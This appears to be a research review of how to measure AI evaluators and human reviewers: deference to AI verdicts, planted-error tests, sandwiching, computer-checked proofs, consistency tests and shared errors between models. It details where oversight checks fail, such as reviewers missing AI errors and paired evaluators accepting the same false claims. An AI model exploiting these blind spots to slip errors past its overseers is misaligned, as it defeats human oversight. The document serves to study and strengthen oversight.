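Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a grading check that required no subject knowledge. They showed each teacher a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. The fair grade was 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was. Each teacher then entered a grade. Keeping the 5 would be three points too harsh in the first version and three points too lenient in the second.

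| The grade of 5 was | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of a harsh error uncorrected when they believed it came from an AI, by 22% of the gap under the "colleague" label. The label made no detectable difference for lenient errors. Goulas et al. explain the harsh result mainly by how competent teachers thought the AI was. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions.

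The gaps are larger than the effect of the label. Even with every answer marked on the screen, teachers ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair grade on average. Some of this may reflect their own standards, since a teacher may feel that one correct answer in five deserves more than a 2. No group graded the exercise without a suggested grade, so the size of this effect is unknown. But removing the word "AI" from a review form would probably achieve little if the reviewer still sees the suggested 5.

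### An assistant that is always wrong

Reviewers who work with an evaluator for a while might learn to distrust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this hope in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that had instructions to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. These are the shares who then switched to its answer in the first three experiments:

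| The fifth question was one the participant | Feedback after each question | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| felt unsure about | yes | 95% | 61% |
| felt unsure about | no | 90% | 89% |
| had answered correctly and with confidence | yes | 67% | 21% |
| had answered correctly and with confidence | no | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the assistant's influence (the gap between 38% and 48% is within chance). With feedback, people became warier, but 61% of the unsure participants still followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times. About 40% would have switched by chance.

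Trust was high from the start and fell only when feedback showed that the assistant was wrong. In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one, but they followed it just as readily.

Unlike an honest evaluator, the assistant had instructions to persuade, and most participants were students with no money at stake. In the third experiment, a bare statement of the answer persuaded only 17% of participants, while a conversation persuaded 42%. A written verdict with reasons probably falls between the two. The lack of feedback is realistic, though, because a reviewer of hard-to-supervise work seldom learns who was right.

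### Why reviewers miss errors, and what to do about it

Reviewers may miss a wrong verdict because they don't know enough, don't have enough time or defer to the evaluator. The catch rate alone doesn't show which, but a developer can find out by comparing three groups. One group sees verdicts the developer knows are wrong, another judges the same work without seeing any verdict, and the third sees the verdicts but has twice as long. If the group without verdicts does better than the first, deference is part of the problem. If the extra time helps, the reviewers were rushed. If neither makes a difference, the reviewers probably don't know enough. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested for deference in text labelling by comparing annotators who worked alone with annotators who saw labels suggested by an AI.

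When people **lack the knowledge** to check the work, experts are needed. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two doctoral students in security judged 50 findings without seeing the AI judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In the other two, the judge had rejected a finding that matched a known vulnerability. Experts can also miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

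Choosing reviewers by their self-rated expertise or confidence is also risky. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who rated their expertise higher answered more accurately, but the assistant swayed them just as easily. Of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. It is better to choose reviewers by their measured catch rate. None of these studies gave experts and non-experts the same wrong verdicts, so they don't show how much expertise helps.

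Reviewers who **lack time** should check a smaller sample and spend longer on each item. For example, if an evaluator is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers who skim 1,000 verdicts and catch 20% of the errors find 10, an apparent error rate of 1%. If they instead spend four times as long on each of 250 verdicts, and this raises their catch rate to 80%, they again find about 10 errors, but the apparent rate is 4%, much closer to the true rate.

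It is uncertain whether extra time raises the catch rate that far. The examiners of the Polish legal drafts found the faults only on closer reading, but they were experts with official criteria. Recchia's participants had 20 minutes and grew more confident in wrong answers. More time probably helps people who know enough to use it and have not already accepted the evaluator's judgment.

The remedy for **deference** is to hide the verdict until the reviewer has judged the work, and it has the most direct evidence of the remedies. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment, trainee teachers who judged first did better mainly when the AI's recommendation was wrong. Those who saw a wrong recommendation first did worse than people with no AI. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*,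 people weighing testimony in legal cases were also more accurate if they judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment. When the assessment was right, seeing it first gave no reliable advantage in the larger of two experiments, so hiding it may not reduce accuracy much.

Hiding the evaluator's verdict also protects reviewers from picking up its errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants sorted patterns of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that was wrong about one kind of pattern. They misjudged 35% of those patterns, compared with 4% among people working unaided. In the next phase, the rates were 24% and 6%. A warning that the AI could make mistakes lowered the 24% to 15% but hardly changed the 35%. People who have worked with an evaluator for months may therefore be a poor choice to write the answer key used to test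 it.

Reviewers who know that a sample contains only work the evaluator passed also know its verdict on every item, so the sample should include rejected work too. Judging from scratch also takes longer than checking a verdict. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes a less laborious approach in which experts write down what a good answer must contain and the AI only looks for those points. The human judgement then comes first, but the AI's matching goes unchecked unless someone samples that step too.

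Regular feedback may help where reviewers must see the verdict. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) tracked human reviewers in live use. Auditors scored the reviewers and the AI judge against the same labels. Each score was the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so someone who accepts everything scores zero. The reviewers' scores rose by 0.11 to 0.16 over the audited period, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback.

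### Errors that people catch and models miss

People who catch few errors can still be useful if they catch ones that a second AI evaluator would miss. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images offered as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between two models' results (right or wrong on each image) was 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. A person's judgement therefore added more new information than another model's did.

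Some errors by AI judges are large enough for experts to expose by working independently. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but the AI judge gave the human authors a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2,490 for overall usefulness, based on head-to-head comparisons. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points to a subtler difference. AI judges of clinical notes were especially poor at noticing omissions, whereas the physicians in the study it cites caught omissions about as often as other errors. The tasks differed, so this is only a hint about where to direct human attention.

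People and models can each catch errors that the other misses. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer papers presented their results. The models missed three of them (two faulty Venn diagrams and a mislabelled table), but three of the models found errors that the human had missed.

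*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) gives a larger count, from 89 pitches for management research. A pair of specially trained models judged 33 of them wrongly, and the majority vote of 48 experts was right on 13 of those, a catch rate of 39%. But the experts were also wrong on 32 of the 56 pitches that the models had judged correctly, so overruling the models whenever the experts disagreed would have made the results worse.

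## Building test cases with known answers

Measuring catch rates and detection rates requires items whose correct verdicts somebody already knows. On a hard-to-supervise task, reviewers can't supply those verdicts by judging the items more carefully. A tester can instead put a mistake into sound work, ask someone better qualified, wait for events to settle the question, or use claims that a computer has proved.

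### Planted errors

Inserting an error into sound work is much easier than finding it. A tester who could not review a statistics paper can ask its author to break one step of the analysis and say which one. The tester can then measure the evaluator's detection rate on many papers altered this way and its false-alarm rate on the originals.

A planted error can make a bad test case. The change may be harmless. If a tester deletes an assumption that a proof never uses, an evaluator that still accepts the proof is right. The change may also be too easy to spot. If a tester changes a sample size from 412 to 142 in a table but leaves 412 in the text, the evaluator only has to notice that the two numbers disagree. A real error might not leave that clue, because an author who started with the wrong number would have used it throughout.

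In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built five datasets of long worked solutions, some sound and some flawed, with expert notes on where the flaws are or what is wrong. They asked eight models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what the flaw was. The table gives the best model's results. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sound solutions the model accepted with the share of accepted solutions that were sound.

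| Dataset | Source of the flaws | Telling sound from flawed (F1) | Flaws correctly named | Comparison for naming flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | Models' own mistakes | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | Experts wrote them | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, also shown a correct solution) |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | Models wrote them on request | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, also shown a correct solution) |
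| Python650 (arguments about whether a program works) | Models argued for and against each program | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6% (human experts) |
| CELS, surgery part | Models' solutions, which experts marked sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the difference between noticing a flaw and naming it still matters. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. An evaluator that rejects a flawed proof because of a step that is fine is right only by luck, so a test should count a detection only when the evaluator identifies the planted fault. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reason. The best model named the fault in 40.1% of these, and the experts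 named it in 26.4%.

A Claude model decided whether each description of a flaw matched the expert's, and Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured some styles of description. Using a model this way also puts an unchecked AI evaluator inside the test. Asking for the number of the faulty step avoids the problem, because a simple program can compare two numbers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can locate errors in scientific papers.

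Good items are hard to produce. Only 222 of the 319 medical items and 120 of the 192 items in Lojban, a constructed language, passed the experts' check that the question and answer choices were unambiguous.

### From 30% to 99% on policy papers

Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies. Paying skilled people to review them all would have cost too much. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) therefore wrote CRED, a codebook of the errors such papers can contain, and used it to build a benchmark for AI checkers.

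The first reasoning models detected about 30% of the errors in papers that each had one planted error. The best models detected about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol detected 99% in July, about eighteen months after the first result. The lowest price for detecting half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold in a year.

The 99% applies to papers with one error, and detection falls when a paper contains several, which is probably the usual case. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* that an AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 papers, and severe ones in 842. Separately, the company Refine used several AI models and a brief human review to check 100 papers from leading economics journals, and flagged 4,158 issues. A tester can measure this drop in detection by planting two errors in the same paper and recording whether the evaluator finds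 each.

A checker also needs good precision, meaning a high share of its flags are right. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the precision of Codex 5.5, which had the best detection rate when they chose it. The 99% came from a different model, and a newer model could have improved its detection partly by flagging more. They also found the checkers' confidence scores too unreliable for deciding which papers need no human review.

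### Sound cases and the "Known Good, Known Bad" protocol

If a test includes no sound work, an evaluator that invents faults can look thorough. In November 2026, a widely shared analysis using Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes the astrophysicist Paul Torrey's examination of a few of them. The first on the list concerned a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. Running the checker beforehand on papers that specialists had already examined closely would have shown how often it reports sound statements as errors.

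Published work can contain errors. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), an AI search for counterexamples in 656 older mathematics papers found nothing in only 36% of them. Most of the findings were small gaps or easily repaired errors, but in 6% of the papers a central claim needed reworking. A tester should credit an evaluator for reporting one of these original errors, and so should check every unexpected flag before counting it as a false alarm.

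Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, sets out a procedure that a single teacher or researcher can follow:

1. Work out the correct answer without the AI.
2. Keep a verified version of the case, with nothing wrong in it.
3. Make another version that differs in exactly one fact.
4. Give each version to the AI in a fresh conversation, with a routine request to evaluate it, and later ask for a line-by-line search for inconsistencies.
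5. Recalculate the quantities from the inputs.
6. Find the point where the AI's reasoning goes wrong, and quote it as evidence.
7. Record which system answered, how the tester reached it, and when.

Between the two requests in step 4, the user also tells the AI that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong with the results, without saying what. This shows whether the evaluator changes its verdict under pressure when the evidence is the same.

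Lavinda tried the procedure on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, using a self-written undergraduate laboratory synthesis of adipic acid and five altered versions of it. ChatGPT found three of the five alterations after the routine request and the other two after the remark about the teaching assistant. The line-by-line search turned up no others.

One of the two errors ChatGPT missed at first gave the amount of starting material as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT accepted this amount, concluded that the other ingredient must have limited the reaction, calculated a plausible yield of 51.2% and praised the product's purity. After it noticed the wrong unit, it still gave 51.2%, although the correct yield was 55.5%. Detecting an error and correcting it should therefore be scored separately.

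On the sound version, ChatGPT kept its correct calculation throughout, but under questioning it began to raise doubts, some of them speculative. A tester who had used only the altered versions would have concluded that questioning the evaluator just makes it better. The trial used a single chemistry problem and ran each case once, so the counts are too small to estimate a rate. Some versions changed more than one detail, and Lavinda knew which version each answer belonged to when scoring it.

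### Experts who can check what the reviewer cannot

In a design called sandwiching, researchers use an AI whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get correct results from the AI with the method the researchers are testing, without seeing the experts' answers. The researchers then check the results against those answers to find out whether the method would have worked without experts.

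The 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues is an early example of sandwiching. Ordinary participants were the non-experts, a language model was in the middle, and the published answers to two existing tests stood in for the experts. This kept the cost down, but the study scored only people's final answers, which can be right just because people deferred to the model. A sandwiching test of an evaluator should therefore include verdicts that experts know to be wrong and report how many of them the non-experts reject.

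A single expert's answers can be too incomplete to serve as an answer key. In *FindTheFlaws*, the single clinician named only about a third of the medical flaws that several clinicians had identified together. Some of the other answers may have described real faults in different terms, but a tester who used that clinician's answers as the key would have marked many correct evaluator verdicts as wrong. Having two experts judge independently exposes such cases. Discarding the items on which they disagree makes the key more reliable, but it also removes the hardest items and makes the evaluator look better than it is.

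Experts need less time to check particular objections than whole papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 mistakes that a checker based on GPT-5 had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The study covered only objective mistakes, such as those in formulas and calculations. A review of this kind can't show how many mistakes the checker missed. The precision figure may also be too high if the experts deferred to the checker's explanations.

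Sandwiching becomes harder as models overtake experts. Whoever supplies the correct answers then needs an advantage other than skill, such as more time, the raw data, or having run the experiment. In one test from the 2022 study, for example, the question writers had read the whole story, while participants had five minutes with it.

### Outcomes that become known later

Some verdicts can be checked later, once errors in the work have come to light. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. In May 2025, the best model found 21.1% of them, with a precision of 6.1%. Low precision is hard to interpret with this kind of answer key, because a published paper can also contain real errors that nobody has recorded.

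Papers withdrawn by their own authors are another source of test cases. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started from 6,018 preprints that were probably withdrawn because of critical errors. Many of the withdrawal notices mention only "some mistakes", so the researchers used another LLM to help pick out the usable ones. Building an answer key this way takes little effort, but the key contains only errors that somebody noticed. A paper that hasn't been withdrawn may still be wrong, so this source supplies few cases that can be trusted to be sound.

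A model's training data may also have included the answer. The economist Alexis Akira Toda tested several models on four published theory papers with errors he had helped identify or correct. He warns that such contamination complicates his results, as Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) reports. The withdrawn preprints date from September 2024 or earlier, so current models may have trained on their withdrawal notices.

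An evaluator can't have learned the results of a study that finished after its training data ends, and it can't look them up if it has no web access. A tester can therefore ask it for verdicts on studies whose results are not yet public, store the verdicts, and compare them with the results when they appear. These studies stop being a fair test for newer models that have trained on the results.

Chance limits what we can learn by checking an evaluator's verdicts against later results. Suppose an evaluator has to predict which planned trials will detect a real effect, and each sound trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. An evaluator that recognises every sound design will still appear to be wrong about one in five of them, on average. The results can also come too late. If the evaluator has to judge what a set of experiments implies about a future model, nobody can check its verdict until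 that model exists, and the laboratory may have to act on the verdict before then.

### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can supply an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months to finish it.

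Nobody has to read the proof's lines, because Lean's kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that separate computer checks confirmed both the proof and a later, shorter version of 76,000 lines.

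People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The simplest formula for the function works only where the real part is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. A formal statement that accidentally covered only that region would be true and easy to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof. A reader therefore has to examine the final statement, the definitions behind it and any assumptions the proof adds.

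This can take expert work even when there is little to read. Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes, 379 times the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people had to check. But the statements used 218 definitions written specially for them, which the wider community had not examined. Four weeks after publication, experts were still disputing whether one of the ten results meant what OpenAI said it did.

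A developer can test an evaluator by giving it claims in ordinary language, some formally proved and some formally disproved, and comparing its verdicts with the results from Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs. Those results establish only whether each claim is true. A written proof of a true theorem can still contain a bad step, so testing an evaluator on written arguments also requires either a formal version of each step or planted errors. Most work that is hard to supervise can't be put into Lean, because the dispute is about what the evidence means.

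### How many test cases are enough

If an evaluator misses a share m of planted errors, the chance that it catches all n of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ

An evaluator that misses 1% of errors has about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300 planted errors, and the chance is lower at higher miss rates. If an evaluator does catch all 300, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%. For a perfect result, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of planted errors.

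| Planted errors, all caught | Miss rate below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. When right answers are rare, an evaluator may have to accept no more than one wrong answer in a thousand. Showing that it meets this standard would take about 3,000 planted errors with no misses. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms on sound cases.

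The limit holds only for the kinds of error tested. Three hundred variations on one arithmetic slip would reveal almost nothing about how the evaluator handles a biased sample. If the 300 cases instead cover ten kinds of error, with 30 examples of each, a perfect result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 9.5% on any one kind.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

The main objection to planted errors is that people plant the ones they can imagine. Suppose 80% of the errors an evaluator meets in use are of kinds that its testers planted, and it catches 99% of those but only 30% of the rest. The test shows a detection rate of 99%, while its true rate in use is about 85%. Planting more errors of the same kinds would make the 99% estimate more precise but no closer to 85%.

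One reply is that testers don't have to think up the errors themselves. The medical part of *FindTheFlaws* uses mistakes that models made on their own. Testers can also plant errors in bulk and see which ones get through, without having to guess beforehand. In *Verify the Verifier*, Houngninou and colleagues (2026) inserted 564 bugs into four parts of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. Sixty-eight of them changed how the design behaved and took effect during testing, but the design still passed. The researchers used an LLM to compare the test records with the specification and confirmed 41 of the 68 as violations, each with a formal check that failed on the buggy design and held on the original. But bulk planting suits small, local changes, not larger errors such as choosing the wrong method for a whole study.

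Whenever a real error gets past the evaluator, testers can also add it to the list and plant similar errors in the next test. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect CRED to grow and do not claim that it covers every error. A list built this way improves steadily, but it includes each new kind of error only after one has done damage.

Testing the same evaluator on planted and real errors can show how much the objection matters in practice. The evidence so far supports the objection. In Toda's test, no model found a true error without substantial human guidance, although by February 2026 the best models were already catching five in six of CRED's planted errors. The comparison is rough, because Toda used only four papers, from a different branch of economics. The errors in those papers had also got past human referees, so they were probably harder to find than average.

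A high score on planted errors is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate of how well the evaluator will perform in use. A low score is evidence of a weak evaluator even if the objection holds, because an evaluator that misses simple errors that people can imagine is unlikely to do better on subtler ones.

None of this helps with a mistake that a whole field shares, such as relying on a standard method that is invalid. Experts won't plant the mistake in test cases because they don't recognize it, and they will mark work that contains it as sound. A later outcome may expose it. A consistency test, which needs no answer key, may also expose it if the mistake leads the evaluator to contradict itself.

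## Checks that need no answer key: consistency tests and second evaluators

In a consistency test, a tester gives an evaluator several items whose correct verdicts are related in a known way. If the evaluator's verdicts don't fit that relation, at least one is wrong, even if the tester can't tell which. A second evaluator can also expose errors without an answer key, because when two evaluators disagree about a claim, one of them must be wrong. Neither method catches an error that one evaluator makes consistently and the other shares, so a developer also needs a rough estimate of how common such errors are.

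### When one evaluator contradicts itself

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) sets out the general method. The tester looks for items whose correct verdicts must be related in a known way. For example, a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, the tester can tell before any match is played that the model has made an error.

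These relations suit evaluators that grade or review work:

| What the tester changes | What correct verdicts must do |
|---|---|
| The order of two answers | Prefer the same answer both times |
| The wording, but not the meaning | Stay the same |
| An irrelevant detail, such as the author's name | Stay the same |
| One thing for the worse, such as adding an error | Not improve |
| A claim, to its exact opposite | Accept one and reject the other |
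| The pairing, among three answers A, B and C | Prefer A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C |

Contradictions also give a minimum for the evaluator's error rate. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 claims and their exact opposites, and on 12 of the pairs it accepts both or rejects both. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong verdict, so at least 12 of the 200 verdicts (6%) are wrong. The true rate is higher if, on any of the other 88 pairs, the evaluator accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

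The method works even when the evaluator is far better at the task than the tester. Fluri and colleagues tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any person. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position can't change who is winning. The program rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Across 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An amateur can see that these ratings conflict without being able to rate the positions.

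Large contradictions were rare, so a small random sample would probably have contained none. A search program that repeatedly altered positions to make the ratings conflict more found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did.

Language models contradicted themselves more often. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite, the sum was more than 20 points away from 100% in 10.9% of cases. Rewording a question moved the forecast by more than 20 points in 12.5% of cases. Another test used bail decisions, where a worse criminal record should not help a suspect. Of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused bail to 78 but granted it when the researchers made the same suspect's record worse.

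These models are old, but one result probably still matters. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together, large contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large changes in its answers after rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who adjusts an evaluator until it passes one consistency test can't assume it is more consistent in general, and should keep some tests out of the adjustment process.

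Two precautions make contradictions easier to interpret. Someone should read the reworded items to check that they keep their original meaning, since a change in meaning can justify a different verdict. The tester should also repeat some items unchanged to see how much the verdicts vary by chance. In Fluri and colleagues' rewording test, chance explained less than a fifth of the large differences.

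### What contradictions say about accuracy

Feng and colleagues built SAGE, a set of consistency tests for AI judges. For each question, a judge compares every pair of six answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability, and in the hard version they all come from one model. The most consistent of 13 judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave contradictory verdicts on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. The other judges did so on 27% to 57% of the hard pairs.

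SAGE also counts how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.1 changes on the hard version, so if the answers have a true ranking, at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. About 3.75 of those 4.1 changes would be needed just to make the two orders agree, so the order swap found nearly all the inconsistency that the full ranking test did.

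Among the 13 judges, those that contradicted themselves more also tended to make more errors on 599 questions with known preferences. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical. A consistency test can thus help a developer choose between evaluators, although it doesn't measure their error rates. A full run costs less than $7 on an inexpensive model.

Some contradictions may arise only because the two answers are about equally good. When different people judged the two orders of a hard pair, they disagreed 33% of the time. Such reversals may be chance rather than a steady preference for the first answer, which may partly explain why the rates in SAGE are so much higher than the order bias Soumik measured, which was at most 0.04.

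Shifting standards also cause contradictions. When a judge wrote one rubric for each question and used it for every pair of answers, contradictions between the two orders fell by 16%. Without a fixed rubric, the judge had apparently been applying different criteria to different pairs for the same question.

An evaluator can pass these tests and still be badly wrong. One that always prefers the longer answer will choose the same answer whichever comes first, and its verdicts on any set of answers will form a consistent ranking from longest to shortest. Only a test that changes the length would expose this bias. A second evaluator may also help reveal it, provided it doesn't prefer long answers too.

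### How often two evaluators accept the same false claim

If two evaluators both accept a false claim, they agree and nothing gets flagged. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. How often it happens depends on the share of false claims that each evaluator accepts, p₁ and p₂, and on their error correlation, r. The correlation is zero if one evaluator's misses say nothing about the other's, and positive if they tend to miss the same claims. The share of false claims that both accept is

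p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two evaluators. The table applies it to one evaluator that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5%.

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the better evaluator's misses that disagreement exposes |
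|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the better evaluator accepts only 5% of false claims. False agreement reaches that limit when the weaker evaluator misses everything the better one misses, plus some other false claims. Because of those extra misses, the maximum correlation is 0.69 instead of 1.

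Correlation accounts for a larger share of false agreement when evaluators are more accurate. In this example, that share is about 80% at r = 0.3. If both evaluators accepted 40% of false claims, false agreement would be 23% at the same correlation, but only about a third of that would come from correlation and the rest from chance overlap.

### Measurements on 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement between 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They judged five sets of claims, including simple facts, popular misconceptions and statements about a supplied passage. The researchers compared the models in pairs on each set, making 498 comparisons in total.

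The researchers read each model's verdict in two ways. They measured the probability that its text output gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true, and they applied a probe to its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to tell true claims from false ones by these numbers. A model's activations sometimes contain information that its answer does not, so probes might catch errors that reading the text would miss.

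| How the researchers read the verdicts | False claims that both accept | Expected by chance | Added by correlation | Average error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text output | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 0.25 |
| Activation probe | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% | 0.28 |

Probes reduced false agreement by about a third. Almost all of that reduction came from the probes' greater accuracy, because their errors were at least as correlated as those in the text. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better one's misses.

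The comparison favours the probes in that only they were trained on labelled claims. But it also helps the text verdicts, because the researchers raised the threshold for acceptance to correct for the models answering "Yes" too readily. Before this correction, 30.2% of false claims were accepted by both text verdicts in a pair. The models also answered without reasoning first, so these rates are probably too high for current evaluators. Probes require access to a model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give to customers.

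### The consistency floor

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues establish a minimum without that knowledge by applying a consistency test to two evaluators at once. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both evaluators accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. The minimum, called the consistency floor, is the share of pairs on which this happens.

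Suppose two evaluators judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%, while false agreement is 10%. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject its true opposite. Those verdicts are consistent, so no contradiction test can distinguish them from correct ones.

Most of the false agreement can remain hidden. After the correction for saying "Yes" too readily, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the false agreement between text verdicts, depending on the set of claims. For probes, it accounted for between 5% and 77%. The floor tends to be lowest for evaluators that have learned to treat opposites consistently, because they rarely accept both claims even when they are wrong. A low floor therefore doesn't rule out a problem, although a high one proves that there is one.

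Checking more unlabelled claims won't reveal the rest. Suppose both evaluators accept claim A and reject its opposite, B. They are both right if A is true and both wrong if B is true, but their verdicts are the same either way. Nobody can tell the two cases apart without knowing which claim is true or making an assumption about it. Gorbett and colleagues also tried a standard statistical method that estimates error rates from patterns of agreement. It assumes that evaluators err independently, so it tends to count shared errors as right answers. On film reviews, the actual rate of false agreement between text verdicts exceeded the method's estimated upper limit for 51 of 78 model pairs.

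The floor also depends on the claims being real opposites. "The experiments support the theory" and "The experiments leave room for doubt" can both be true, so two evaluators that accept both may have made no error. On hard-to-supervise tasks, it may be difficult to write pairs in which exactly one claim must be true.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Choosing a second evaluator from another company or model family to avoid shared errors did little to reduce false agreement in Gorbett and colleagues' data. It lowered the average error correlation between probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. Individual results ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family was a poor guide to how many errors it would share with another model.

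The gain might be larger for more accurate evaluators, because correlation accounts for a larger share of their false agreement. In the example with miss rates of 10% and 5%, lowering the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 would reduce false agreement by about a quarter, which would still leave it well above the rate for independent evaluators.

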